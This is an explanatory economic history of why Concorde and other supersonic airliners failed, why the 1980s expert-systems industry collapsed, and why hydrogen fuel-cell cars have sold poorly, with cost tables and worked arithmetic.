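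The niche was also fragile. An Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in 2000, and air travel fell after the attacks of September 2001. Air France, which had never done as well with Concorde as British Airways, wanted to stop flying it. British Airways would then have had to pay for maintenance and spare parts alone, nearly doubling its bill, so both airlines retired their Concordes in 2003.

### The American and Soviet airliners

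President Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner in June 1963, the day after Pan American reserved Concordes. The government chose Boeing's design, the 2707, at the end of 1966. Its wings would swing outwards for landing and fold back for supersonic flight, but the hinges and extra structure made it too heavy to cross the Atlantic. In 1968 Boeing switched to a fixed wing. The new version would have weighed 100,000 pounds more than a 747, cost twice as much and carried two-thirds as many passengers.

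Boeing was paying for the 747 with its own money, but it objected to providing even a quarter of the money for the supersonic 2707. Environmental groups campaigned against the noise and the expense, and Congress stopped the funding in 1971. By then the government had spent more than $800 million, and Boeing had built only a wooden mock-up.

The Soviet Tu-144 first flew in December 1968, two months before Concorde. The Tu-144 had to burn fuel in its exhaust continuously to stay supersonic, which limited the early version's range to about 1,600 miles. The cabin was so loud that passengers passed notes to each other. A Tu-144 crashed at the Paris air show in 1973. The state airline Aeroflot carried passengers on it only from November 1977 to June 1978, and abandoned it in 1983. Aeroflot found the aircraft too expensive to run, even though it was state-owned and the designers had not needed to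 please a market.

### How many people would pay for speed?

Dividing the extra fare by the hours saved gives the hourly value that a passenger must place on time to choose the faster flight. Concorde took about three and a half hours between London and New York, and an ordinary jet takes about seven. British Airways at first charged about 25 per cent more for Concorde than for first class. In round figures close to those of the late 1990s, a one-way ticket cost $400 in economy, $2,500 in business class, $4,000 in first class and $5,000 on Concorde.

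| Ticket the passenger would otherwise buy | Extra fare for Concorde | Value of an hour at which Concorde is worth it | Yearly pay at that rate, for 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | $1,000 | $290 | $570,000 |
| Business class | $2,500 | $710 | $1.4 million |
| Economy | $4,600 | $1,310 | $2.6 million |

The table shows that Concorde's natural customers were people who already flew first class, although travellers may not value an hour at exactly what they earn in it, and some bought tickets for the experience or because an employer was paying. Even first-class customers had to weigh the time saved against comfort, because first class on slower airliners had more comfortable seats and, from the mid-1990s, beds. An overnight passenger who sleeps well loses few useful hours.

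A Concorde flying 7.5 hours a day could make two North Atlantic crossings. With 100 seats, 70 per cent of them full, it would carry about 51,000 passengers a year, so 150 Concordes would have needed 7.7 million passengers a year. In the early 1970s, scheduled airlines carried about ten million people a year across the North Atlantic. If one in twenty flew first class, and all of those had switched to Concorde, they would have filled about ten aircraft. Rich travellers crossed other oceans too, but the North Atlantic was the best market.

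The 747, which entered service in 1970, was aimed at everyone else. It flew no faster than the 707 but had more than twice as many seats, which lowered the cost per seat. Concorde cost about twice as much to buy as a 747 and had about a quarter of the seats, so an airline paid about eight times as much per seat. Supporters of supersonic flight pointed out that a faster aircraft can make more trips. If Concorde had made twice as many trips as a 747, its purchase cost per seat would have been about four times as high for each trip, but British Airways did not have enough passengers or routes to fly it that often.

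Airlines on the North Atlantic had long competed on service, because international agreements kept fares high. A faster aircraft suited that competition. By the time Concorde arrived, however, price competition had taken over, as The Spectator's *Basic principles* (1977) observed.

### Fuel, the overland ban, politics or cost?

Pan American pulled out of Concorde nine months before the oil shock of October 1973, which is a popular explanation for the aircraft's failure. The shock's effect on fuel costs was also small relative to the fare. Concorde burned about 250 gallons per seat on an Atlantic crossing and a 747 about 70. Jet fuel rose from roughly 12 cents a gallon to between 30 and 40 cents, which widened the gap in fuel cost between them by about $45 a seat, when a one-way Concorde ticket cost some $800. The second oil shock hurt more. In August 1979, The Spectator (1979) reported that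 both airlines flying Concorde privately admitted they might suspend routes. Yet British Airways made Concorde profitable a few years later, when fuel still cost far more than it had in 1973.

Boom Supersonic, an American company that hopes to build a new supersonic airliner, puts more weight on regulation. Its *Why hasn't airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* argues that the ban on supersonic flight over land ruined the business case, although it also calls Concorde's economics unworkable. The United States adopted its ban in 1973, two years after Congress stopped the 2707, but manufacturers had expected it since the late 1960s. The ban ruled out supersonic flight on routes such as New York to Los Angeles, and other countries had similar rules.

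The ban cannot explain why Concorde did so poorly over the sea. The London to New York route is almost all ocean, yet the airline made a profit on it only after the write-off. But the ban did reduce the number of aircraft that could be sold, which may have kept the cost of building each one high. In aircraft manufacturing, the learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles, has often been around 20 per cent. At that rate, if the sixteenth Concorde cost twice what an airline would pay, the cost would have fallen to the price at about the 140th aircraft. If it cost three times the price, that would have happened at about the 490th. The makers would have lost money on nearly all the earlier ones.

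At the end of 1973, the manufacturers accepted that the existing design would sell only about forty aircraft. They asked for another £150 million to develop a quieter version with a longer range, of which they expected to sell at least 130. *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023) reports from the British archives that officials from five departments did not believe them. The officials were probably right, because fares were so far above those on a 747.

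Derek John, a former marketing director of the British Aircraft Corporation, blamed delays for Concorde's poor sales. He thought Pan American, Qantas and Japan Airlines had been serious customers who lost patience as certification slipped. If Concorde had been ready earlier, it would have faced less competition from the 747 and a few more might have sold, but each would still have cost more to build than airlines would pay.

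Politics mostly worked in Concorde's favour. By 1970 officials at the Ministry of Technology were advising their minister that Concorde was "not an economic project", but Kelsey shows that the minister kept much of their case from the Cabinet. In 1971 the head of the government's policy review staff wrote: "Concorde is a commercial disaster. It should never have been started." He still recommended finishing it, for political reasons. Opponents did delay Concorde's flights to New York and helped to end the Boeing 2707, but Boeing had already told the US government that it would not fund the 2707's production itself.

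The basic cost of supersonic flight is therefore the best explanation. High drag and a small payload made each seat expensive, and too few people valued their time enough to pay for one. The overland ban shrank the market further, and high fuel prices raised fares.

### Henderson's verdict

The economist David Henderson, who had worked in the British Treasury and the Ministry of Aviation, published a cost-benefit study of Concorde and Britain's home-grown nuclear power station design, the advanced gas-cooled reactor. In *Two British Errors* (1977), he estimated that the two programmes had together lost £4.4 billion in 1975 prices. Kelsey puts this at about £33 billion in 2023 prices, and notes that it was 12 to 13 times what all British universities then spent on research in a year.

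Concorde's share was probably about £2.3 billion, which is what remains of the total after subtracting Henderson's upper estimate of £2.1 billion for the reactors, as reported in Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*. This estimate for Concorde is roughly three times the £727 million in cash that the British government had spent on the aircraft by October 1977 (Hansard, 1977). Converting 1960s spending to 1975 prices would close some of the gap, and cost-benefit studies usually also add interest on money tied up for years.

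Henderson thought that state engineers who favoured the projects had too much influence over ministers. He also blamed the civil service's sense of decorum, which kept doubts inside each department and left no one personally responsible for advice. Kelsey's archival work largely supports this, but Kelsey disputes Henderson's claim that the government had learned nothing. By 1974 the government had cut production from the planned 150 aircraft to 16, and it never again tried anything similar in civil aviation.

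Soft Machines criticises the reactor estimate because Henderson compared the British design with American reactors that turned out to be far more expensive than he had assumed. The Concorde estimate does not depend on such a comparison. A better objection came from Jean Rech, one of the aircraft's French engineers, who said that Concorde had taught European companies to work together and so helped to create Airbus. He was probably partly right, especially about the factories in Toulouse. But a British study of suppliers in 1971 found that most of their work on Concorde was fairly routine. Britain had also cancelled a large subsonic airliner, the BAC 3-11, in 1970, partly because it couldn't afford both it and Concorde.

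### The revival

Boom wants to sell an airliner called Overture, which would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7. Boom's small test aircraft, the XB-1, first broke the sound barrier on 28 January 2025 (Tiedetuubi, *Boom Supersonic XB-1 lensi yliäänen nopeudella*, 2025). The company retired it the next month after a second supersonic flight (Wicho, *Boom Supersonic retira el demostrador XB-1 tras su segundo vuelo supersónico*, 2025).

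The XB-1 also demonstrated "Mach cutoff" (BNN Bloomberg, *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde*, 2026). Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air above, so shock waves from a high aircraft bend upwards as they descend. If the aircraft flies only slightly faster than sound, up to about Mach 1.3 in good conditions, the boom turns back before reaching the ground.

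NASA's X-59, which first flew in October 2025, is shaped to soften the sonic boom. Its long, thin nose and top-mounted engine should keep the shock waves from merging into one loud bang. NASA plans to fly it over American towns and ask residents whether they mind the softer thump.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed on 2 July 2026 to replace the 1973 ban with a noise limit. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* explains that an aircraft could fly at any speed over land if its boom raised the air pressure at the surface by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom raised it by about 2 pounds per square foot. The American rule would be interim because an international noise standard is not due until about 2031. The FAA has not yet decided how much noise supersonic aircraft may make at take-off. The House of Representatives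 passed a bill in March 2026 that would require the agency to lift the ban within a year, and a Senate committee approved a similar bill in July.

The proposed limit suits flights at Mach cutoff, which would save much less time than Concorde did. At Mach 1.2, a flight from New York to Los Angeles would be about an hour and a half shorter. A passenger who values an hour at $290, as in the first-class example, would pay about $430 extra to save that time. Overture could fly at full speed only over the sea unless its boom were far quieter than any previous airliner's.

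Boom has some advantages over the engineers of the 1960s. Computers can now do much of the work that once took years in wind tunnels, carbon fibre is lighter than aluminium and copes better with heat, and far more people fly between rich cities. Overture would not use the afterburners that made Concorde so loud at take-off. But a supersonic jet still uses much more fuel per seat than a slower one, and Boom must recover its development costs from fairly few sales. If developing Overture costs $8 billion, Boom has to recover $40 million per aircraft if it sells 200, and $160 million if it sells 50.

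The engine is the biggest doubt about Boom's supersonic airliner. Electronic Specifier's *Supersonic air travel* reports that Rolls-Royce, General Electric and Pratt & Whitney all declined to develop one, so Boom is designing its own, called Symphony. Boom also plans to use the same core in a 42-megawatt turbine to generate electricity for AI data centres. Turbine sales could pay for some of the engine's development or become the company's main business.

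Boom has been aiming for 2029, but United Airlines, one of its largest customers, no longer expects it to meet that date. EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026) quotes United's head, Scott Kirby, as saying in an interview released on 28 October, "It's not going to happen in '29."

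## Why did the expert-systems boom of the 1980s end?

Most of the companies that sold expert systems struggled, largely because each customer needed a new set of rules and people had to write them. The systems did work, and the best known of them saved its owner millions of dollars a year. But writing new rules for each customer reduced the usual advantage of software over products like reactors and Concorde, which is that a company can copy a finished program for almost nothing and so earn more with every sale.

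### Inside an expert system

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and if-then rules about a subject, and the inference engine is a general program that applies them to the case at hand. In principle, a company could keep the same engine and replace rules about infections with rules about loans. Because people write all the rules, these programs are a form of "good old-fashioned AI" (GOFAI).

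Suppose a heating company builds an expert system to diagnose faults. Its knowledge base includes these rules:

- If the radiators are cold and the boiler has power, the boiler is not heating the water.
- If the boiler is not heating the water and the pressure gauge reads below 1 bar, the system has lost water.
- If the system has lost water and the floor under a radiator is wet, that radiator is leaking.
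- If a radiator is leaking, close its valves and call a plumber.

A customer types in that the radiators are cold, the boiler's light is on, the gauge reads 0.6 bar and the bedroom carpet is wet under the radiator. The cold radiators and the lit boiler satisfy the first rule, so the engine adds "the boiler is not heating the water" to its list of facts. That new fact and the gauge reading satisfy the next rule, and this process, called forward chaining, continues until the program displays its advice. An engine can also chain backwards, starting from a possible conclusion such as a leak and searching for facts that would support it. Either way, it can print the rules it used so that a plumber can check the reasoning.

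In August a new tenant wants to dry some washing, finds the radiators cold and consults the program. The landlord has turned the heating off for the summer, but the boiler's light is still on. The gauge reads 0.9 bar because cold water takes up less room than hot, and the carpet is wet because the tenant overwatered a plant on the windowsill. The cold radiators, lit boiler, low pressure and wet carpet match the rules, so the program diagnoses a leak. A plumber would have asked whether the heating was switched on. The company could add a rule about summer, but that rule would need exceptions for cold weeks in June, and the program would still lack a rule for overwatered plants.

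Researchers call this weakness brittleness. A doctor usually notices when a case is strange and asks a colleague. The heating program has no such check, so it prints its diagnosis of a leak just as it would in an ordinary case.

The early systems performed well within their limits. Stanford University's MYCIN, written in the 1970s, helped doctors choose antibiotics. One of its rules applied to meningitis patients whose stained cultures showed no organisms. If the infection might be bacterial and the patient had serious burns, the rule counted this as evidence for a particular bacterium. According to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a history of the period's AI companies, MYCIN's recommendations were about as accurate as a physician's. But doctors never adopted it for routine care, and it was a different program, with a much more mundane task, that persuaded businesses to invest.

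### XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then a large American computer maker, let customers choose the parts for their computers from a long list. Some orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. Technical editors had to check each order, which caused a bottleneck, and DEC had tried and failed several times to automate the job.

John McDermott and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a rule-based program for the task and delivered it in 1980 to DEC, which called it XCON. Most of its rules covered very small decisions. For example, one rule, which the University of Auckland has put into near-English, helps decide whether a particular disk drive can go into a cabinet.

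By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that it saved DEC $25 million a year, while another common estimate is $40 million over six years. The lower estimate works out to $500 per order, and the higher one, if it applied to all six years, to about $1,900. Both are believable for computers that often cost more than $100,000, though $25 million probably describes the busiest years.

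According to Time, XCON was for several years the only expert system in commercial use by which other companies could judge the technology. It was an unusually favourable example, because DEC had thousands of similar orders to check and its own engineers had decided which parts fitted together, so the company already had the right answers. A bank that wanted to copy the judgment of its best loan officer had neither advantage.

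### The surge of money

Four American companies led the market for expert-system software: Carnegie Group, IntelliCorp, Teknowledge and Inference. By 1986 they had raised about $72 million between them, some of it from customers such as Ford, Boeing and General Motors. Phillips puts sales of expert systems at $74 million in 1985 and reports a forecast of $800 million for 1990, which would have required growth of 61 per cent a year. Forecasts for the whole AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, but actual revenue was about $400 million.

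These figures are rough because reputable magazines printed very different numbers for the same year. They also leave out the salaries of the teams that companies hired to write their own rules, which may well have cost more than the software.

Governments joined in, partly out of fear of one another. In the early 1980s Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would process logical rules directly and in parallel. The project had spent more than ¥50 billion, or about $400 million, by the time it ended in 1992. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor, warned Americans about the Japanese challenge in a popular 1983 book. He had also co-founded Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, companies that stood to gain if Americans heeded the warning.

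Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme, for which the government and industry set aside £350 million. That same year, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, began its Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on the initiative by 1993, according to the bookseller ThriftBooks's description of *Strategic Computing* (2002), Roland and Shiman's history of the programme.

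Only part of this money went to expert systems. Alvey also funded work on microchips and speech technology. War on the Rocks describes Strategic Computing as a pyramid, with microelectronics and computer design at the bottom and AI applications meant to build on them. DARPA also used the programme to buy specialised AI computers for researchers, according to the Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program*. This made the agency one of the industry's important customers as well as a funder of its research, so sales in the mid-1980s overstated private demand.

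### Why the special computers lost

Most American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language designed for handling symbols and lists. Lisp ran slowly on the computers of the 1970s, so engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a machine for it. In 1980 some of these engineers founded two rival companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI). LMI initially charged $100,000 per machine. Buyers got windows, a mouse and excellent programming tools, which few other computers then offered.

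In 1986 the market for Lisp machines was worth $200 million, and Symbolics had 58 per cent of it. By one estimate, the makers had sold about 7,000 machines in total by 1988.

A specialised computer is worth buying only while it stays ahead of general-purpose ones. Suppose a Lisp machine runs Lisp four times as fast as an ordinary workstation but costs twice as much, so it does twice the work per dollar. If workstations double in speed every 18 months and the Lisp machine doesn't improve, that advantage disappears in 18 months. If the Lisp machine doubles in speed every two years, the advantage lasts six years. Lisp machine makers therefore had to keep designing new processors, and they had few customers to pay for them. A processor that costs $30 million to design adds $10,000 to the price of each machine if the company sells 3,000, but only $100 if it sells 300,000.

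Symbolics cut the price of its Lisp machines from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. Meanwhile, Sun Microsystems and others sold cheaper workstations that could also run Lisp. Phillips reports that by 1987 everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one. LMI filed for bankruptcy that April. Texas Instruments, another maker, left the market in 1991, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in January 1993. By 1999 an ordinary DEC computer could emulate Symbolics' chips in software and run its programs about as fast as the chips had.

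Symbolics was also badly run. In 1986 it signed ten-year leases on offices it turned out not to need. But Tom Knight, one of the Lisp machine's designers, told Phillips the company would probably have struggled even under better managers. Lisp machines lost to an established technology that kept improving, much as the Stirling engine had.

Expert-system software had problems beyond the price of the hardware it ran on. If that price had been the main obstacle, cheaper computers should have set off a second boom. Software companies that moved early to personal computers or common programming languages did better than those that waited. But Gold Hill, which was selling a $495 version of Lisp for personal computers by 1984, was laying off staff in 1990 too.

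### Why the software was expensive

A company that wanted an expert system often bought a shell, which is an inference engine with an empty knowledge base. Someone then had to interview experts and turn their answers into rules. This was slow because good experts are busy and often can't explain how they reach a judgment. Researchers called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

The sellers had hoped that customers would do this work themselves. Phillips found that most customers' computing departments could not, because the shells had been designed by and for the best programmers in American universities, so the sellers had to send their own specialists. If a shell costs $50,000 and filling it takes two specialists a year at $100,000 each, the finished system costs $250,000. A second customer in a different business has to pay nearly all of that again. Sellers could copy the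 shell cheaply, but each working system required more labor, so their revenue could grow only as fast as they hired people.

Carnegie Group relied on custom work, which provided 90 per cent of its revenue in 1986 and still 70 per cent in 1990. It had not made a profit by 1989. Programs written in Lisp also needed special connections to customers' databases, and few programmers outside universities knew the language. Many companies built a prototype that impressed their managers but never put it into use.

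Companies that did put a system into use then had to maintain it. XCON's knowledge base grew as DEC added products, and DEC estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of the product knowledge changed every year (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993, *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*). The table applies that rate to XCON at four sizes. It also gives the number of possible pairs of rules, because a new rule can conflict with any existing one.

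| XCON | Rules | Rules changing each year | Possible pairs of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| On delivery, 1980 | 750 | 300 to 375 | 280,000 |
| About a year later | 1,000 | 400 to 500 | 500,000 |
| By 1984 | 2,500 | 1,000 to 1,250 | 3.1 million |
| Late 1980s | 6,000 | 2,400 to 3,000 | 18 million |

When the knowledge base reached 6,000 rules, DEC had to make ten to twelve changes every working day. The number of rules had grown eightfold and the number of pairs of rules 64-fold. The work grew far less than that, because most pairs never interact and DEC divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise. Still, DEC eventually had to develop special techniques to keep the program manageable.

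Maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, according to *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's insider account of AI at DEC. The engineers who first took over XCON didn't know the language it was written in and needed about a year of help from Carnegie Mellon. DEC later set up a 14-week course for maintainers, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

Whether XCON was worth its upkeep depends on which savings estimate is right. If 50 people maintained it at $100,000 each, which is a guess, upkeep cost $5 million a year. That is a fifth of the higher estimate of $25 million in annual savings, but most of the lower estimate of $6.7 million. Much of the upkeep was a fixed cost, and few companies had as many orders as DEC to spread it over. A computer maker with a tenth of DEC's orders and an equally long parts list would have needed nearly as many rules, and would have lost money on either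 estimate.

### What happened to the early systems

XCON is only one system, and a famous one. The best evidence on the rest comes from Gill (1995), *Early Expert-Systems*. Gill took a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems and used a telephone survey to find an important subset of them and collect details on each. Between 1987 and 1992, most fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. If two-thirds disappeared over those five years, companies dropped an average of about a fifth of their remaining systems each year.

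Gill found that the short-lived systems fell out of use mainly because users did not accept them, developers left, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities changed. Most of them had not failed technically or economically.

Some of the problems Gill classed as managerial probably stemmed from the technology, because the systems needed so much upkeep. A company could lose a system when its developer left because few other people could maintain the rules, and Polit's account of XCON shows how long it took to train a replacement. A change in priorities also threatens a program that needs constant maintenance more than one that can run for years without it.

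The true survival rate was probably below one-third, because the catalogue included only systems that were finished and publicised, which leaves out the many abandoned prototypes. But companies replace ordinary software too, and without a similar survey of payroll or stock-control programs from the same years, nobody can say how much worse than normal a one-third survival rate was.

Small systems seem to have done better than large ones, as one would expect, since a small knowledge base costs less to build and keep current. The consultancy Butler Cox (1987) found only a few successful large applications but many small ones that brought business benefits, and it advised its clients that the technology was ready for serious use. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, some of which had cut tasks from days to minutes. These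 records probably omit many failures, because companies rarely publish articles about software they have given up on.

### The AI winter

The fall in funding and interest that followed is known as the AI winter. Researchers had been using the phrase since 1984, when a panel at their main American conference spoke of "deep unease" about the boom (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985, *The Dark Ages of AI*). In the late 1980s DARPA cut much of its funding for AI research, which had made up a large part of the market. Companies that had relied on government contracts found it hard to switch to corporate customers. Newspapers that had celebrated AI began to write that it was finished.

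The cuts made the collapse worse but probably did not start it. LMI was bankrupt by April 1987, and corporate customers were already leaving prototypes unused. But Gill noted in 1995 that many companies remained enthusiastic about expert systems and continued to develop important ones.

The government programmes did not reach their main goals. Japan's project produced working parallel computers, but these were also specialised hardware, and ordinary processors were improving quickly. Strategic Computing aimed to build machines such as a self-driving military vehicle. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history, concludes that the programme's results were mixed and that many of its goals were premature. One DARPA-backed planning program, DART, did succeed. It helped schedule the movement of troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War, and DARPA later said the savings had repaid all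 its spending on AI.

### Cyc and the case for more rules

Supporters of GOFAI had a good reply to the complaint about brittleness. They said expert systems made silly mistakes because they contained only specialist knowledge. The heating program would not have diagnosed a leak if it had also contained the facts that people turn off their heating in summer and that overwatered plants drip. With enough common sense of this kind, a program could rely on it when its specialist rules did not cover a case.

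In 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat started a project called Cyc at a research consortium in Texas, which American companies had formed in response to the Fifth Generation project. His staff wrote common-sense facts and rules by hand. He first thought the work would take ten years, and in 1989 the estimate was five more years. The consortium dropped Cyc at the end of 1994, after several funders had complained about the overheads, and Lenat moved it to a new company, Cycorp. In 1999 a former partner in the project told Phillips that a consumer product was about ten years away.

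By later estimates, Cyc had taken about $200 million and 2,000 years of human work by the time Lenat died in 2023, and it held some 30 million common-sense facts and rules. Each entry had cost less than $7 on average, but nobody could say how many entries would be enough. Lenat had expected Cyc to eventually contain enough knowledge to learn most of the rest by reading, but it never did. Cycorp found some customers, including government agencies and the drug company Glaxo, but it remained small.

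Cyc's record is strong evidence that writing more rules by hand would not have been enough at any affordable cost. If common sense built up as Lenat expected, each million entries should have made the next million easier to add and the program noticeably more capable, but after 30 million there was little sign of either. Supporters can still argue that a larger Cyc might have worked, since $200 million over four decades is only about $5 million a year, far less than the government programmes spent. No experiment can rule this out, because it is always possible to ask for more rules.

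### Did the method fail, or only the industry?

Many programmers reject the word "failure" because rule-based methods are now part of ordinary software. Phillips's title comes from an industry joke that once a program succeeded, nobody called it AI any more. All four leading companies still existed in some form in 1999, mostly selling software for customer service or business processes. Neuron Data, which had sold expert-system shells, was by then selling "business rules" software for managing customer relationships.

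The methods survived in systems such as PROSE, at the American telephone company AT&T. PROSE did the same job as XCON, but for telephone equipment, where one product could have more than 100,000 possible configurations. Manually prepared specifications had generally taken seven to fourteen days to reach the factory, whereas PROSE could send a valid order at the push of a button. Some of the products it configured changed nearly as fast as DEC's, but Wright and colleagues describe three improvements on XCON: product knowledge was almost all in one place, the software automatically flagged many contradictions, and the descriptions were plain enough for product experts to check. PROSE also ran on ordinary computers, was written in a common language and was connected to AT&T's ordering and billing systems.

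Much of PROSE's knowledge came from engineering documents that already stated which parts could go together. Many rule-based programs in use today, such as those that calculate taxes or decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit, also use rules that were already written down. Legislators or managers wrote them, so nobody has to extract them from an expert, and a case the rules don't cover is often a gap in the law or policy as well as in the program.

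The argument that expert systems survived in later software can be overstated. Programmers were writing if-then statements long before expert systems, and tax software would exist without MYCIN. Solvers, which search for an arrangement that satisfies a list of constraints, such as a timetable for airline crews, owe as much to mathematicians who studied logistics as to AI researchers. The more distinctive inheritance from expert systems is the practice of keeping the rules separate from the engine, so that people can read, check and change them without rewriting the program.

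The method therefore found lasting uses wherever people could state the rules and afford to keep them current, but the industry failed. Expert systems never won a broad market as a separate product, and the special computers built for them disappeared. GOFAI also failed technically at matching an expert's judgment across unfamiliar cases. Researchers later pursued that goal with neural networks, which learn from examples instead of hand-written rules.

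## Why have hydrogen fuel-cell cars sold so poorly?

A fuel-cell car depends on hydrogen filling stations, unlike an expert system, which the buyer could run on an office computer. Few companies will build these stations until there are many more fuel-cell cars. Governments have spent heavily to solve this problem, but battery cars now outnumber fuel-cell cars by several hundred to one.

### How a fuel cell works

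A fuel cell combines hydrogen with oxygen from the air, as a flame does, but it releases much of the energy as electricity. Hydrogen flows over a platinum catalyst, which splits each molecule into two protons and two electrons. A thin plastic membrane lets the protons through but blocks the electrons, which have to go round by a wire and power the car's motor on the way. On the other side of the membrane, protons, electrons and oxygen join to form water:

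H₂ → 2H⁺ + 2e⁻, then ½O₂ + 2H⁺ + 2e⁻ → H₂O

One cell produces only about 0.7 volts under load, so Toyota's fuel-cell car, the Mirai, has a stack of 330. The stack turns roughly 55 per cent of the hydrogen's energy into electricity and the rest into heat. A small battery stores energy from braking and helps the car accelerate.

The Mirai holds 5.6 kilograms of hydrogen at about 700 times atmospheric pressure, takes about five minutes to fill and has an official American range of 402 miles. The hydrogen contains about 187 kWh of energy, of which about 103 kWh reaches the motor. The tanks weigh about 100 kilograms. The lead-acid batteries in some electric cars of the 1990s stored about 35 watt-hours per kilogram, so a battery with the same useful energy would have weighed nearly three tonnes. A modern lithium battery of that capacity weighs about 600 kilograms, which a large car can carry.

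In the 1990s, hydrogen looked like the only way to build a car that had no harmful exhaust but could be used much like a petrol car. California had ruled in 1990 that carmakers would have to sell zero-emission cars, and governments of oil-importing countries liked a fuel they could make at home. But how clean a fuel-cell car is depends on how its hydrogen is made. The International Energy Agency reports in its *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* that low-emission hydrogen still meets less than 1 per cent of world demand. Most of the rest is made from natural gas and coal.

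### The money

In 1997 Ford agreed to put about $420 million in cash, technology and assets into an alliance with Daimler-Benz and Ballard, a Canadian fuel-cell company. General Motors had spent more than $1 billion on fuel cells by the late 2000s. In 2018 Hyundai and its suppliers announced plans to invest 7.6 trillion won, then about $6.7 billion, by 2030.

In 2003, President George W. Bush announced a five-year American research programme worth $1.2 billion. South Korea's government and companies agreed in 2018 to spend 2.6 trillion won, about $2.3 billion, over five years. Japan's 2023 strategy called for 15 trillion yen of public and private investment in hydrogen over 15 years, though most of that is for industry and power stations. These sums can't be added together, because they overlap and include plans that companies may not have carried out.

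Fuel-cell vehicles still receive public subsidies. According to the IEA, the Korean government launched a $390 million programme in early 2026 to subsidise about 8,000 vehicles, including 6,000 cars and 1,800 buses. That averages $49,000 a vehicle, although the buses probably receive a large share of the money.

### What the carmakers sold

Toyota has sold roughly 28,000 Mirais since 2014, with a peak of about 5,900 in 2021. Honda leased or sold about 2,000 fuel-cell versions of its Clarity before ending production in 2021. Hyundai has done best. Koreans bought more than 10,000 of its Nexo cars in 2022 but fewer than 3,000 in 2024. By October 2026 the company had sold 50,262 fuel-cell vehicles in South Korea, including buses and trucks (Linders, 2026, in *Hyundai Leads the Charge in Hydrogen Vehicle Sales in South Korea*).

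World sales of fuel-cell vehicles of all kinds peaked at 20,704 in 2022 and fell to 12,866 in 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Hydrogen Vehicle Sales Decline for Second Consecutive Year* (2025). They recovered to 16,011 in 2025. SNE Research's *Global FCEV Market Grows 24.4% YoY in 2025* (2026) attributes the recovery to Hyundai's new Nexo and to Chinese buyers who rushed to buy before a tax change. Hyundai sold 6,861 vehicles that year, Toyota 1,168 and Honda 185.

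The table combines regional figures from the price-reporting agency Argus with electric-car sales from the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). The electric-car figures include plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine.

| Region | Fuel-cell vehicles, 2024 | Fuel-cell vehicles, 2025 | Electric cars, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 7,113 | 7,797 | over 13 million |
| South Korea | 3,688 | 6,802 | over 200,000 |
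| Europe | 736 | 566 | 4.2 million |
| Japan | 686 | 430 | just over 100,000 |
| United States | 586 | 365 | about 1.5 million |
| World | 12,866 | 16,011 | over 20 million |

Nearly all the Chinese fuel-cell vehicles were trucks and buses. The IEA found that Chinese buyers bought only five fuel-cell cars in 2025 and that world sales were just over 7,000. About 65 per cent of the electric cars sold that year ran on batteries alone, and these outsold fuel-cell cars by more than 1,800 to one.

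The IEA counts almost 130,000 fuel-cell vehicles at the end of 2025, including more than 35,000 trucks and 15,000 buses, which leaves fewer than 80,000 cars and vans. Grube and Sander (2025), in *Deployment of Fuel Cell Vehicles in Road Transport*, used data from early 2025 to estimate a fleet of nearly 100,000 vehicles, 69 per cent of them cars. Adding the year's sales gives about 76,000 cars, which fits the IEA count well. The world's electric fleet was nearly 80 million, according to pv magazine Australia's *Nearly 30% of cars sold in 2026 to be electric* (2026). If two-thirds of those have no petrol engine, there are about 700 battery cars for every fuel-cell car.

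### From 100 kWh of electricity to the wheels

Clean hydrogen usually comes from an electrolyser, which uses electricity to split water. A fuel-cell car and a battery car can therefore start with the same 100 kWh from a wind farm, and the power lines lose about 5 kWh of it.

An electrolyser needs about 52 kWh to make a kilogram of hydrogen, and compressing, moving and chilling it takes roughly another 5 kWh. That kilogram contains 33.3 kWh of energy. The fuel cell converts 55 per cent of this to electricity, and the motor and its electronics deliver about 90 per cent of that electricity to the wheels. In a battery car, the charger and battery together lose about 12 per cent, and the motor loses about 10 per cent, as in the fuel-cell car. Hydrogen's energy content is fixed, but the other figures vary with the equipment and the weather.

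| Stage | Fuel-cell car, kWh left | Battery car, kWh left |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the wind farm | 100 | 100 |
| After the power lines | 95 | 95 |
| Stored as hydrogen, or delivered by the battery | 56 | 84 |
| Electricity from the fuel cell | 31 | not needed |
| At the wheels | 28 | 75 |

Official consumption figures for real cars lead to a similar result. The Mirai's range and tank size imply that it uses about 0.87 kilograms of hydrogen per 100 kilometres, so it would travel about 190 kilometres on the original 100 kWh. A battery saloon of similar size draws about 18 kWh from the wall per 100 kilometres and would travel about 530 kilometres.

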